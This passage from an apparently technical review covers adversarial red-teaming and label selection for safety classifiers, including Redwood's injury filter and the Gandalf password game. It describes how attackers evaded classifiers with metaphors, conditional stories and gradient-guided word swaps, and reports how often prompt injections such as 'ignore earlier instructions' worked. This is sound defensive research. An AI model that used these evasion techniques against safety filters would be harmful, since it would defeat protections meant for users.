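The team didn't run a fourth round of the same kind, so the 50% figure is for attacks aimed at the previous version. Instead, they had workers attack the final classifier with replies inside a conversation, and 77% of the attempts got past both that classifier and the original one. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but harmful as an answer to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves, and the classifier had learned to judge messages one at a time. The team collected 3,000 such replies and trained new models on them.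 The best one reached an F1 of 66% with the conversation as context and 59% without it.

Two workers checked each harmless message in the training data. Dinan and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the attacks, so they seem to have relied on the attackers' own judgment that their messages were offensive. The harmless messages were also ordinary small talk, so the training data included no harmless text in the style of the attacks. That may be one reason the classifier became too quick to flag messages. On Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 82% to 86%, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the share of flags that were false alarms roughly doubled.

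In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues dealt with both problems in a larger project on hate speech. Over four rounds, twenty trained annotators tried to fool a series of classifiers with hateful text that looked harmless and harmless text that looked hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were made by slightly editing the other half to reverse the label, for instance by replacing a mention of an ethnic group with one of the local council.

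In the first round, a second annotator checked every entry and marked 1,011 as wrong, which experts then reviewed. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, and one person checked each edit. Experts reviewed between 760 and 981 disputed entries a round. The table includes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, like kappa, but also works when the number of labellers varies. The F1 scores average the results for hateful and harmless text.

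| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries collected | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Entries that fooled the classifier under attack | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| F1 of the classifier under attack | 44.8 | 66.1 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| F1 of the fourth classifier | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | not reported | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The classifier attacked in round 4 had been trained on the first three rounds, so the bottom row of F1 scores compares its performance on old and new attacks. It did well on the oldest attacks and much worse on all later ones. Progress also slowed, with the first classifier scoring 60.9 on round 4's attacks, the third 74.8 and the fourth 76.0.

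The error rates make the improvement look neater than it was, because annotators wrote the edits without seeing the classifier's prediction, and round 1 had no edits. But the annotators also gained experience and their attacks became harder, so the classifier could have improved somewhat even when its error rate stayed at 28%. Accuracy rose much more on HateCheck, a separate set of test sentences, from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth. However, before round 2 the team had given annotators a list of known weaknesses much like those that HateCheck tests.

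Vidgen and colleagues link the fall in alpha to a rise in what they call animosity, meaning implicit or subtle abuse, which people find harder to agree on. Anyone planning many rounds faces a similar risk, because once blunt attacks stop working, attackers move towards the boundary of the policy, where labels are more useful but less reliable.

Classifiers can also learn the attackers' writing habits instead of the harm. After round 2, the classifier's high scores dropped substantially when the team tested it on text from annotators whose writing it hadn't trained on. The team made sure that about half of every test set came from such annotators. The team also banned fill-in-the-blank sentences in which only the name of the group changed, because the classifier learned those too easily.

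### Redwood's task

By 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was using the method for a more ambitious purpose: to prevent failures so serious that a system must not make even one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a deliberately simple stand-in for such a failure. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, and a classifier rejects the new sentence if it introduces an injury. The system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one, and stops after 100.

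Redwood counted harm as an injury if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did a sentence revealing that an injury already in the story was worse than it had seemed. The team chose the task of detecting injuries because people without special training could recognise a failure and a small model could learn the task. Its classifier had 304 million parameters.

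Injuries were uncommon even in fan fiction, so the researchers searched the stories with hand-written rules. For example, the word "sliced" suggested an injury if it appeared near a weapon and not near bread. They labelled 166,210 texts found in this way and trained a baseline classifier on them. Three rounds of attack followed, each using a different method.

| Source of training texts | Number | Labelled as injuries |
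|---|---|---|
| Stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attacks written with tools | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote a story and its continuation on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit the text if the score fell below 0.05 and they believed somebody in it got hurt. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, and the team kept only the paraphrases that were classified as harmless.

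For the third round, the team built two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, which it identified by computing how much a small change to each word's internal representation would change the score. The other let the contractor click on a word and see plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. In one session reproduced in the paper, someone lowered a text's score from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes by alternating between suggested words and manual edits to restore the meaning.

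After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. It also switched to a newer classifier partway through the rounds that involved people, because attackers who face an unchanged classifier can keep using the same trick.

### Labelling the attacks

More than 100 people labelled the texts, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Most of these contractors worked through the freelance site Upwork or the labelling company Surge AI. Each had to label ten test texts correctly before starting. Labellers didn't know whether a text came from a story or an attacker. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the team counted "Unsure" as an injury because they wanted the classifier to err towards caution.

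Most training texts (89%) had only one labeller each. When a text had conflicting labels, a staff member's label took priority, then the most common label, then the more severe one. Every text in the test sets got two labels, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements.

Labellers confirmed fewer than half of the handwritten attacks as injurious, although the contractors who submitted them had believed they all were. A team that relied on its attackers' judgement, as Dinan and colleagues apparently did, would have trained on hundreds of harmless texts labelled as injurious. The problem would have been worse with the paraphrases. A paraphrase that loses the injury is likely to get past the classifier, so keeping only those that get past it favours texts that are no longer attacks. OpenAI's unlabelled synthetic texts, which made its classifier worse, may have had a similar problem. Once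 labelled correctly, the rejected texts are useful because they are harmless but written in the style of an attack.

The labellers also found attacks more ambiguous than ordinary stories. The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary test texts and 10.2% of attacks. Cohen's kappa is about 0.92 for the ordinary texts, assuming both labellers found injuries at the final rate of 2.4%, and about 0.62 for the attacks, assuming 84% were injurious, as in the final test set. Kappa is usually lower when harm is rare, so the smaller share of injurious texts can't explain the higher figure for ordinary texts.

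### Choosing a threshold

Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest filter that readers wouldn't notice. Contractors compared pairs of continuations for quality, ignoring injury, and the team worked out how often they would prefer filtered text to unfiltered text. A rate of 50% means that filtering doesn't reduce quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident that the rate stayed above 48%.

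The thresholds ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0021, so the filter rejected a sentence if the classifier gave it an injury score of about 0.2% or more. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, filtered continuations won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons, depending on the classifier.

A threshold this strict rejects about a quarter of harmless sentences. That hardly matters in this system, because the generator can write another. A classifier that screens users' messages can't replace the ones it rejects, and blocking one harmless request in four would make the product unusable. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of their system's reliability to the strict threshold and say that other tasks may not allow it.

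### Time to failure

At these thresholds, the baseline classifier and the classifier trained on all the attacks each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set of 100,033 texts. The extra training may still have made a difference on ordinary text, because with 2 misses the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. The team would have had to label about a million texts to expect 20 misses.

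The team therefore measured how long people took to find a failure:

T = total time spent attacking / number of successful attacks

Every day for 14 days, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was. The page rescaled the scores so that the target always appeared to be 0.05. A timer stopped after five minutes of inactivity, and other contractors confirmed that each successful text described an injury. The table gives T in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals. The times for attacks by hand come from a smaller experiment, so their intervals are wide.

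| Method of attack | Baseline classifier | Classifier trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With tools | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Training on attacks doubled the time needed to find a failure, both by hand and with tools. The tools cut that time by a third or more, so most of the benefit of training disappears if attackers start using them. Finding a failure in the improved classifier with tools took only slightly longer than finding one in the baseline by hand.

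Suppose that successes arrive at a steady rate. The chance that a contractor finds at least one failure within t minutes is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A contractor working with tools for an hour finds a failure 99% of the time against the baseline classifier and 90% of the time against the improved one. In an eight-hour day, the contractor would find about 18 failures in the improved classifier, compared with 37 in the baseline. This is real progress, but the improved classifier is still very far from reliable enough for uses where it must never fail.

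Time to failure remains informative when random testing finds almost nothing, and Anthropic has since counted hours of red-teaming against its own classifiers. However, the time depends on the attackers, their tools and the definition of success. Two teams can't compare their times unless they share all three, and a single team can be misled if its contractors improve between versions. Redwood avoided this second problem by having the same people attack old and new classifiers during the same two weeks.

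### The attacks that still worked

Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, chose people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and the patience to keep trying. Surge said that obvious ideas, including euphemisms and double negatives, failed from the start. It said that metaphors worked, as did stories that set up a condition for avoiding harm and then mentioned that nobody met it.

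The final classifier's failures were mostly of this indirect kind. In a typical one, the text implies that something terrible happened to a character the day before. A researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which one they had fooled, and found those against the later versions somewhat less severe. Attacks aimed at the final classifier also worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so training had probably left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

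The remaining failures were not all borderline. One of the researchers took about an hour with the same tools to get an unmistakable death past a classifier, in a sentence where a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The contractors had no particular reason to look for such cases, since a vague injury that scored below the threshold counted as much as a gruesome one. The average of 26 minutes to find any failure is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to find a severe one.

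A labelling mistake makes the average harder to interpret. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, labellers of the test sets couldn't answer "Unsure", and many ambiguous attacks were labelled "Yes". Some attacks counted as successes may not have been classifier failures, in which case the true times were longer.

The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. The attackers in the test used the same word-replacement tool that had produced part of the training data, and a classifier can learn to flag the slightly odd prose that results. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks by hand slowed down just as much. But the contractors came from a similar pool and had similar instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would work against different kinds of attackers.

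### Do attacks help with ordinary text?

Any team that trains a classifier on attacks needs to know how the training affects its handling of ordinary messages. The most careful evidence comes from other language tasks, and two 2021 studies seem to contradict each other.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers either to try to fool one of two question-answering models or simply to write questions. Workers read the openings of Wikipedia articles and wrote five questions about each. Everyone received the same base pay, and those who faced a model got a bonus for each question it answered wrongly. Other workers validated about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a worker's questions if at least 20% of the checked ones were wrong. The project took seven months and cost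 about $50,000.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same articles. The table shows how often the model RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The attackers had been trying to fool a different model, BERT.

| Training questions (11,300) | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written normally | Test: an older dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
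| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Random choice from the attackers' questions | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Questions written normally | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

Training on successful attacks made models better at handling other attacks but worse elsewhere. On 12 further datasets from other sources, models trained on attacks also usually did worse than models trained on normal questions.

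The questions in the middle row came from people who were trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. They brought nearly all of the gain against attacks with only a small loss on normal questions. Much of the damage seems to come from discarding the failed attempts, so a red team that records only its successes may be making the same mistake.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of attack was too few. Their workers read a paragraph and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements in each of 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs.

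At least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the team kept the statement only if four of the five agreed. The team kept about 70% of the statements written without a model and 63% of those written to attack the changing model, so attacks take more work per usable example even when people write them at the same speed.

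Experts wrote 1,000 test statements about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model, and the team dropped 21 unclear ones. For the first four rounds, the model trained on normal statements did best on this test. By the end of 20 rounds, that model had levelled off, and the one trained on attacks against a changing model made 26% fewer errors. The model trained on attacks against an unchanging model also did better than the one trained on normal statements, but by a smaller margin.

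The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement, since Wallace and colleagues would have reached a similar verdict to Kaushik and colleagues if they had stopped early. Two other differences probably matter as much. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* ends with almost 700 verified attacks per paragraph and tests the model on those same paragraphs, while Kaushik's question-answering study had about three per passage and tested on unfamiliar material. 700 attempts can cover most of the ways to go wrong about one paragraph, but such coverage is impossible for language as a whole. Wallace's team also trained on every verified statement, including those that failed to fool the model, which resembles the middle row of the table more than the top one.

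The results from the safety classifiers are fairly consistent with this explanation. Dinan's team trained only on successful attacks, and its classifier lost precision on Wikipedia comments. Training on attacks did no visible harm to Redwood's classifier on ordinary stories, where the false-positive rate went from 25.5% to 24.5%. Redwood's attack data included thousands of texts that labellers had judged harmless, and all three sets of attack texts together made up only 11% of the final training set. Neither experiment varied these factors deliberately, so the explanation remains a guess. It would be sensible for a safety team to keep a large majority of ordinary traffic in the training set, retain the failed attacks, and check the false-positive rate after every round.

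### What the red-teamers are told

What annotators look for depends on their instructions. When Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of known weaknesses in round 2, some wrote unrealistic sentences to fit the list. In round 3 the team told them to take inspiration from real hateful posts, and in round 4 to study forums that targeted a particular group. Subtle animosity rose from 15% of hateful entries to 24% and then 29%. The classifier also changed between rounds, so the instructions may not explain the whole increase.

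Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined this influence more systematically in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 used programs, and found 13 ways the instructions differed. Some ask for any kind of bad behaviour, while others name a single risk. Some also include worked examples or define each category of harm.

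The researchers then took five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For physical harm, the instructions named physical harm in general, loss of life, or one specific way of causing it. An attacking model used each version to write 100 attacks against each of five target models, or 22,500 attacks in total. The attack method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

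Very broad and very specific instructions produced more successful attacks than those in between, and short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Instructions that included examples tended to be more successful, while those that explicitly defined harm tended to be less so. The researchers found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

The attackers were language models, so the study doesn't show that people respond in the same way. The findings about length, examples and definitions are also weaker than those about detail, because the researchers varied the level of detail themselves, while the other features largely came with the five original texts. With so few texts, it is hard to tell whether length or something else about them made the difference.

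A lower success rate isn't always a reason to drop something from the brief. A definition of harm, for example, may lower the rate by ruling out attacks that a judge would have counted but the team's own policy wouldn't. Vague boundaries can waste attackers' work even when there is a written definition, as at Redwood, where labellers rejected more than half of the handwritten attacks. For training a classifier, the number of confirmed attacks per hour is more useful than the number that got through.

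Coverage needs to be checked separately from the time it takes to find a failure. Feffer and colleagues argue that a red team's instructions limit the harms it can find, and recommend that teams publish the instructions with their results. If the instructions mention only physical harm, the red team may take longer to find a failure after every round even though the classifier is no better at detecting psychological harm than it was at the start.

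## Choosing what to label in abuse detection and the Gandalf game

Red-teaming and ordinary traffic supply far more text than people can label. OpenAI's mixture of random, high-scoring and uncertain texts beat random sampling, but its experiment couldn't separate the effects of the three methods. Researchers in abuse detection have tested selection rules one at a time. They hide the labels in an already labelled dataset and reveal only those for the texts a rule selects, so they can try another rule without new labelling.

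### When abuse is fairly common

In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) built three pools of 20,000 texts from each of two sources, comments by Wikipedia editors and tweets. In each pool, 50%, 10% or 5% of the texts were abusive. Their main classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model with 82 million parameters. They started with 20 labelled texts and used a selection rule to add 50 more per round, up to about 2,000. The table gives the results for least confidence, another name for uncertainty sampling. F1 here is the average of the scores for abusive and harmless texts.

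| Pool | Abusive | F1 with all 20,000 labels | Best F1 with chosen labels | Labels needed for 90% of the full F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 50% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia | 5% | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Tweets | 50% | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets | 10% | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets | 5% | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

On the Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, training on 300 chosen comments matched training on all 20,000, and training on about 600 beat it by 5 points. Least-confidence sampling moved the training set towards an even split of abusive and harmless comments. Some of the gain may come from that balance, which a team could also get by giving abusive comments more weight in training.

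Least confidence beat random sampling on every pool. But on the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, random sampling needed roughly 300 labels to reach 90% of full performance, and least confidence needed only 100 to 150 fewer. Selection therefore explains little of the saving compared with 20,000 labels. Kirk and colleagues credit pretraining, which lets the model learn from a few examples even when they are chosen at random.

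They also tried two forms of diversity sampling, k-means clustering and greedy k-centres (also called core-set selection). Both reached high F1 scores but needed more labels to do so.

Choosing the first 20 texts at random worked as well as choosing them by keyword only when the pool was balanced. When 10% of the pool was abusive, a third of the runs that started from random texts failed, and at 5% they all did. At 5%, 20 random texts have a 36% chance of containing no abuse. The researchers therefore used a list of 652 keywords to find the first examples. The list missed 72% of the abusive Wikipedia comments and 43% of the abusive tweets, so the classifier began with the kind of abuse that is easiest to spot.

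One aim of the study was to protect labellers by showing them fewer texts, but efficient selection can still expose them to more abuse. If half of 220 chosen texts are abusive, labellers read 110 abusive texts, while 320 random texts from the pool with 5% abuse would contain about 16.

### When the harm is rare and the first examples are one-sided

Even at 5%, abuse is far more common than self-harm or hateful threats were in OpenAI's traffic. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) compared random sampling with eight selection rules at a rate of about 1%. It also measured which kinds of harm each rule found, because a classifier can have a good overall F1 and still miss every example of one kind.

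In their harder test, the classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups in social media comments. It started with 50 hateful comments and 50 others. In one version, all 50 hateful comments targeted Muslims, as might happen if a team found them with a keyword search. Each rule then chose 100 comments per round. The researchers repeated every experiment 25 times. The test set contained 63 hateful comments about other religions.

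The classifier trained with least confidence found 2% of those 63, or about one comment. Uncertainty-based rules did worse than random sampling on this measure. Discriminative active learning did best, at 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments that this model most confidently identifies as unlabelled. This favours comments least like those already labelled, regardless of the score the classifier gives them.

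Least confidence probably failed because the classifier had learned to recognise hatred of Muslims and gave other religious hatred low scores, so the rule never selected it for labelling. When Silcock and Löwe changed the better method to draw half its choices from comments the classifier already classified as hateful, it found less of the missing hatred.

The problem doesn't arise in every task. In a second test, the classifier had to find news about world affairs and sport but started only with examples of world news, and almost every rule found the sports news. No rule solved the harder task, where precision stayed below 0.2 throughout, meaning more than four in five flags were false alarms.

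Red-team data can produce the same one-sided start. If the writing-assistant company's first labelled attacks are all written as stage dialogue, its classifier may give low scores to the same requests in another form. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about gender-based online abuse, reduced this risk by drawing its first 50 to 100 texts in each of three languages from different clusters. It used uncertainty to select texts only in later rounds, when a trained classifier could supply the scores.

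The benefit of choosing what to label also depends on the type of classifier. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) trained small classifiers on labels written by a large language model. Choosing examples with a rule based on uncertainty beat random sampling for every type of classifier, but by very different margins. The paper argues that transformers, the type of network behind most guard models, don't naturally produce good estimates of their own uncertainty, and that correcting those estimates takes computation that reduces the benefit.

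One such correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by the same number. In a classifier with two labels, this doesn't change which texts score closest to 0.5, so a safety team can skip it when choosing what to label. The team would still need it to read the scores as probabilities.

### Sorting attacks from the Gandalf game

Gandalf is an online game run by the security company Lakera. A language model has a secret password in its instructions, and the player tries to make the model reveal it. Each level adds defences, such as a filter for certain words or a second model that checks the conversation. Players need the password to advance, so the game can record which attacks succeeded without needing people to label them.

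Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts for *Gandalf the Red* in about five weeks, using a version of the game that randomly assigned the model, the application and the order of some defences. The data had no labels for the techniques used in each prompt. The researchers defined nine techniques, including writing in another language, asking for partial information and asking for a story. A prompt can combine several techniques, so they trained a separate classifier for each technique.

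They first reduced the collection to a pool of about 18,000 prompts by taking 1,000 from each of 18 combinations of level and application. They also kept at most two prompts per player per level, except on the hardest level. Without these limits, the easy first level would have dominated the pool, and one persistent player could have filled part of it with near-copies.

The team then converted each prompt into an embedding x and fitted a logistic regression:

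p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here p is the estimated chance that the prompt uses the technique, and the classifier learns the weights w and the constant b. A prompt lies on the decision boundary when w·x + b is 0, which makes p equal to 0.5. Training also gave the two classes equal total weight, so if 10 of 100 labelled prompts use the technique, a mistake on one of those counts nine times as much as a mistake on one of the other 90.

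Labelling started with random prompts. If a technique was too rare to find that way, the team searched for prompts whose embeddings were close to that of a chosen text. Once there were a few examples with and without the technique, the tool fitted the classifier and showed the labeller the prompt closest to its decision boundary. The classifier was so small that refitting it took almost no time, so the tool could take each answer into account before choosing the next prompt. Picking 50 prompts at once is more likely to select near-copies.

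The team labelled 100 to 200 prompts per technique, 900 to 1,800 in all. It published the resulting predictions for about 36,000 prompts, the last that each player sent in each level. Once it had enough labels, the tool often selected edge cases, such as a prompt that mixed English and Arabic when the labeller was looking for text in other languages. To label these, a labeller has to decide what the category means, as OpenAI's team did in its calibration sessions.

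Pfister and colleagues used the categories to compare techniques across applications. They estimated that telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked about 20% of the time against a general chatbot and 50% against a text summariser. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the nine classifiers, but the team's account of their training gives no error rates. The labelling tool chose most of the labelled prompts for being difficult, so measuring accuracy would take a separate random sample.

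A safety team could use the same method to find which techniques are scarce in its training data. It couldn't train a classifier to detect attacks from this pool alone, since everyone who plays the game is an attacker. The classifiers learned to tell one kind of attack from another, which is easier than picking attacks out of millions of ordinary requests.

### Choosing what a language model imitates

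A team with few examples of a rare harm can have a language model write variants of them instead of finding more. The choice of examples then matters more, because each one leads to several synthetic texts. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) tested this on Reddit posts, using a classifier that sorted them into self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, other emergencies such as fires, and harmless posts.

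The team started with 150 labelled posts and a pool of about 11,000 unlabelled ones. In each of five rounds, a selection rule chose 20 posts, a person labelled them, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variants of each, which kept the original post's label. The team built four training sets this way, one each by random sampling, uncertainty sampling, core-set selection, and a combined rule that clusters the pool and takes the most uncertain posts from every cluster.

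The combined rule produced 30 emergency examples, compared with 24 from uncertainty sampling, 12 from random sampling and none from core-set selection. Each original post came with five variants, so these examples represent five, four, two and zero original posts respectively. Such small numbers depend heavily on luck, and the team built each training set only once.

The table shows the F1 of five classifiers on 2,700 posts, averaged over the six categories. The first, BERT (cased), supplied the uncertainty scores, and the other four trained on the posts chosen for it.

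| Classifier | Random | Uncertainty | Core-set | Clusters and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 63.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT (uncased) | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| DistilBERT (cased) | 57.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| DistilBERT (uncased) | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.0 |

The combined rule beat random sampling for four of the five classifiers, while random sampling did slightly better for BERT (uncased). Averaged over all five, the combined rule scored nearly 4 points higher. Before the team added the synthetic variants, RoBERTa scored 64.3 with the combined rule and 64.2 with random sampling, although some weaker classifiers gained several points from the combined rule.

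The variants don't always fit the label they inherit. The team classed one original post, a question about where to get antidote pens for nerve agents, as an emergency. GPT-3.5 turned it into a question about EpiPens for severe allergies, which looks more like a request for medical advice. OpenAI's classifier got worse when its team added synthetic texts without checking their labels, while Hassan and colleagues' classifiers improved. This may be because OpenAI already had a large labelled set, whereas Hassan's team began with 150 posts, so few that even slightly mislabelled examples can help.

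### Objections to letting the classifier choose

Labels often stay in use after the classifier that selected them has been replaced. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites a warning from 2009 that a training set built by active learning is tied to the model that selected it, and may be less useful to a different kind of model. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) found evidence for this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. A successor model trained on the selected data often did worse than one trained on a random sample of the same size. The best selection rule also varied between datasets, and early success didn't guarantee later success.

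Hassan and colleagues reply that the posts chosen for one classifier helped three of the four others. But all five classifiers are closely related, so this is weak evidence that the labels would help a very different model. The problem is smaller for a company that retrains the same base model every round. When it replaces the base model, it can check whether the selected labels still help by training the new model twice, once on those labels and once on an equal number of random ones. This comparison needs random labels, which is another reason to include some in every round.

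Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on outliers. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that a text may lie near the boundary but far from most other texts, so its label teaches the classifier little about them. In a safety classifier's traffic, a garbled message might be such a text. Taking examples from every cluster limits this waste, provided the clusters are large enough to represent real groups of messages. Core-set selection may make the problem worse because it selects texts far from all the others. This may be why it found no emergencies in the Reddit posts.

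For a safety team, though, an unusual text may be the first sign of a new attack, so Sangfor's guardrail treats a text's distance from the nearest known examples as a warning. A sensible compromise is to have someone glance at the outliers before collecting a full set of labels for them.

A harder objection to answer is that people are also unsure about the texts that confuse a classifier. Simulations hide this problem because they use stored labels, however difficult those were to decide. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem with ten analysts at a financial company, who looked for emails that might be leaking confidential data. For privacy reasons, the analysts couldn't read the messages or open the attachments, so they had to judge by details such as the subject line, file names and sender.

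In each of eight rounds, every analyst labelled 14 emails that the model considered suspicious, 3 that it was unsure about and 3 random ones, and rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 10. Among the analysts who trained a model together, confidence tended to be lower on the uncertain emails than on the suspicious ones, and varied more. These analysts also tended to agree less over the rounds, perhaps because they received no feedback and couldn't discuss cases. The comparison measured confidence, not accuracy, so it doesn't prove that the labels on the uncertain emails were worse.

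The second email study, by Chung, Li and colleagues, tried to avoid the problem by choosing emails that the model was unsure about but the analyst probably wouldn't be. It ranked each unlabelled email by

score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × uncertainty + confidence

Diversity measures how far the email lies from those already labelled. Confidence is estimated to be higher if the email resembles ones that the analyst labelled with confidence. The weight α is the share of the pool that is still unlabelled, so the rule favours diversity at first and shifts towards uncertainty as more emails are labelled.

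The new rule produced an F1 about 10% higher than the same formula without the confidence term. Here the team could also compare the analysts' labels with the verdicts of investigators who had read the full emails. The labels were slightly more accurate under the new rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The analysts were more confident under the new rule only in the early rounds, probably because the easy but informative emails then ran out.

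A safety team would have to change this formula before using it, because with 1,500 labels from a pool of 100,000 prompts, α never falls below 0.985 and uncertainty would hardly count. The team would also need to check the confidence ratings. Analysts who reported more confidence tended to give less accurate labels, and among the weaker analysts, extra confidence went with more mistakes. A rule that relies on such ratings could send analysts the emails they misjudge.

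### Confident mistakes and what red-teaming adds

Even perfect labelling doesn't help with an attack that is never selected for labelling. Suppose a new attack appears in one of every 10,000 prompts and the classifier scores it 0.02. The entropy of that score is 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a score of 0.5. If 4,000 prompts in the pool score between 0.02 and 0.98, uncertainty sampling ranks all of them ahead of the attack, and a team that can label only 2,000 prompts won't reach it. Selecting high-scoring prompts won't find it either.

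Later rounds may not fix the problem. The team retrains the classifier without the attack, so the attack's score may stay near 0.02. Training several models and looking for disagreement may not help if they learned from the same labels and all score the attack near 0.

Random sampling can find it, but only with luck. The chance that n random prompts contain at least one example is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

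A random sample of 2,000 prompts has an 18% chance of including the attack. A team that wants a 95% chance needs about 30,000 labels, and can still expect only three examples. Many selection rules include a small random share. One rule in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models to label text, chooses 10% of its examples uniformly at random. With 2,000 labels, that gives 200 random prompts and a 2% chance that they include the attack.

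Diversity sampling improves the odds of selecting an attack if the attack looks unusual. The play trick from the writing-assistant example doesn't look unusual, because it resembles harmless plays. If a cluster holds 10 such attacks and 200 harmless scripts, five random choices from it have a 22% chance of including at least one attack.

Comparing the classifier with a different kind of detector may work better, since the two are less likely to miss the same attacks. When Pfister and colleagues replayed some of the Gandalf attacks against three different defences, only 14.5% were blocked by all three, and each defence caught some that the other two missed. Prompts on which such detectors disagree are good candidates for labelling, though an attack that gets past all of them will still go unnoticed.

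Red-teamers look for harmful text that gets a low score, so the rarity of the attack in traffic doesn't slow them down. Redwood's contractors, using tools, took 26 minutes on average to find a failure in the improved classifier. At 20 seconds each, labelling 30,000 random prompts would take about 167 hours. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the contractors could submit any failure they found, while the random search is for one particular attack. Red-teamers may also miss the trick real attackers are using.

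A single confirmed attack also makes similar attacks in the pool easier to find. An attack at this rate appears about ten times in a pool of 100,000 prompts. If all ten are among the 200 prompts closest to the red-teamers' example, a similarity search like the one for Gandalf's rare techniques finds them with 200 labels, whereas labelling 200 random prompts would find 0.02 on average. The other 190 prompts are probably harmless text in the style of the attack, which red-team data usually lack. After the team retrains the classifier on both the attacks and the harmless prompts, its scores for further variants may rise from 0.02 towards the middle of the range, where uncertainty sampling can select them.

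## Tracking agreement in Google's ad-safety classifiers and RabakBench

A search for texts similar to a known attack returns harmful and harmless texts that look alike, and someone has to tell them apart. Google's ad-safety team reserves its experts' time for these look-alikes. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how the team finds them and uses agreement between experts to decide when to stop labelling.

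### Pairs of ads with opposite labels

The method starts with a language model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. The team gives it a prompt that defines, say, clickbait, and it labels a large collection of ads. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, and the model misses many of them at this stage.

The team then separately clusters the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled harmless. Where the two sets of clusters overlap, the model is probably confusing the two kinds of ad. Within each overlap, the team looks for pairs of ads that lie close together but have opposite labels, and sends these to experts. If the experts can't review them all, the team prioritises pairs that cover more of the space of ads. The selected ads lie near the decision boundary, as in uncertainty sampling, but come from many parts of it. The method doesn't need scores, so it also suits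 a language model that outputs only yes or no.

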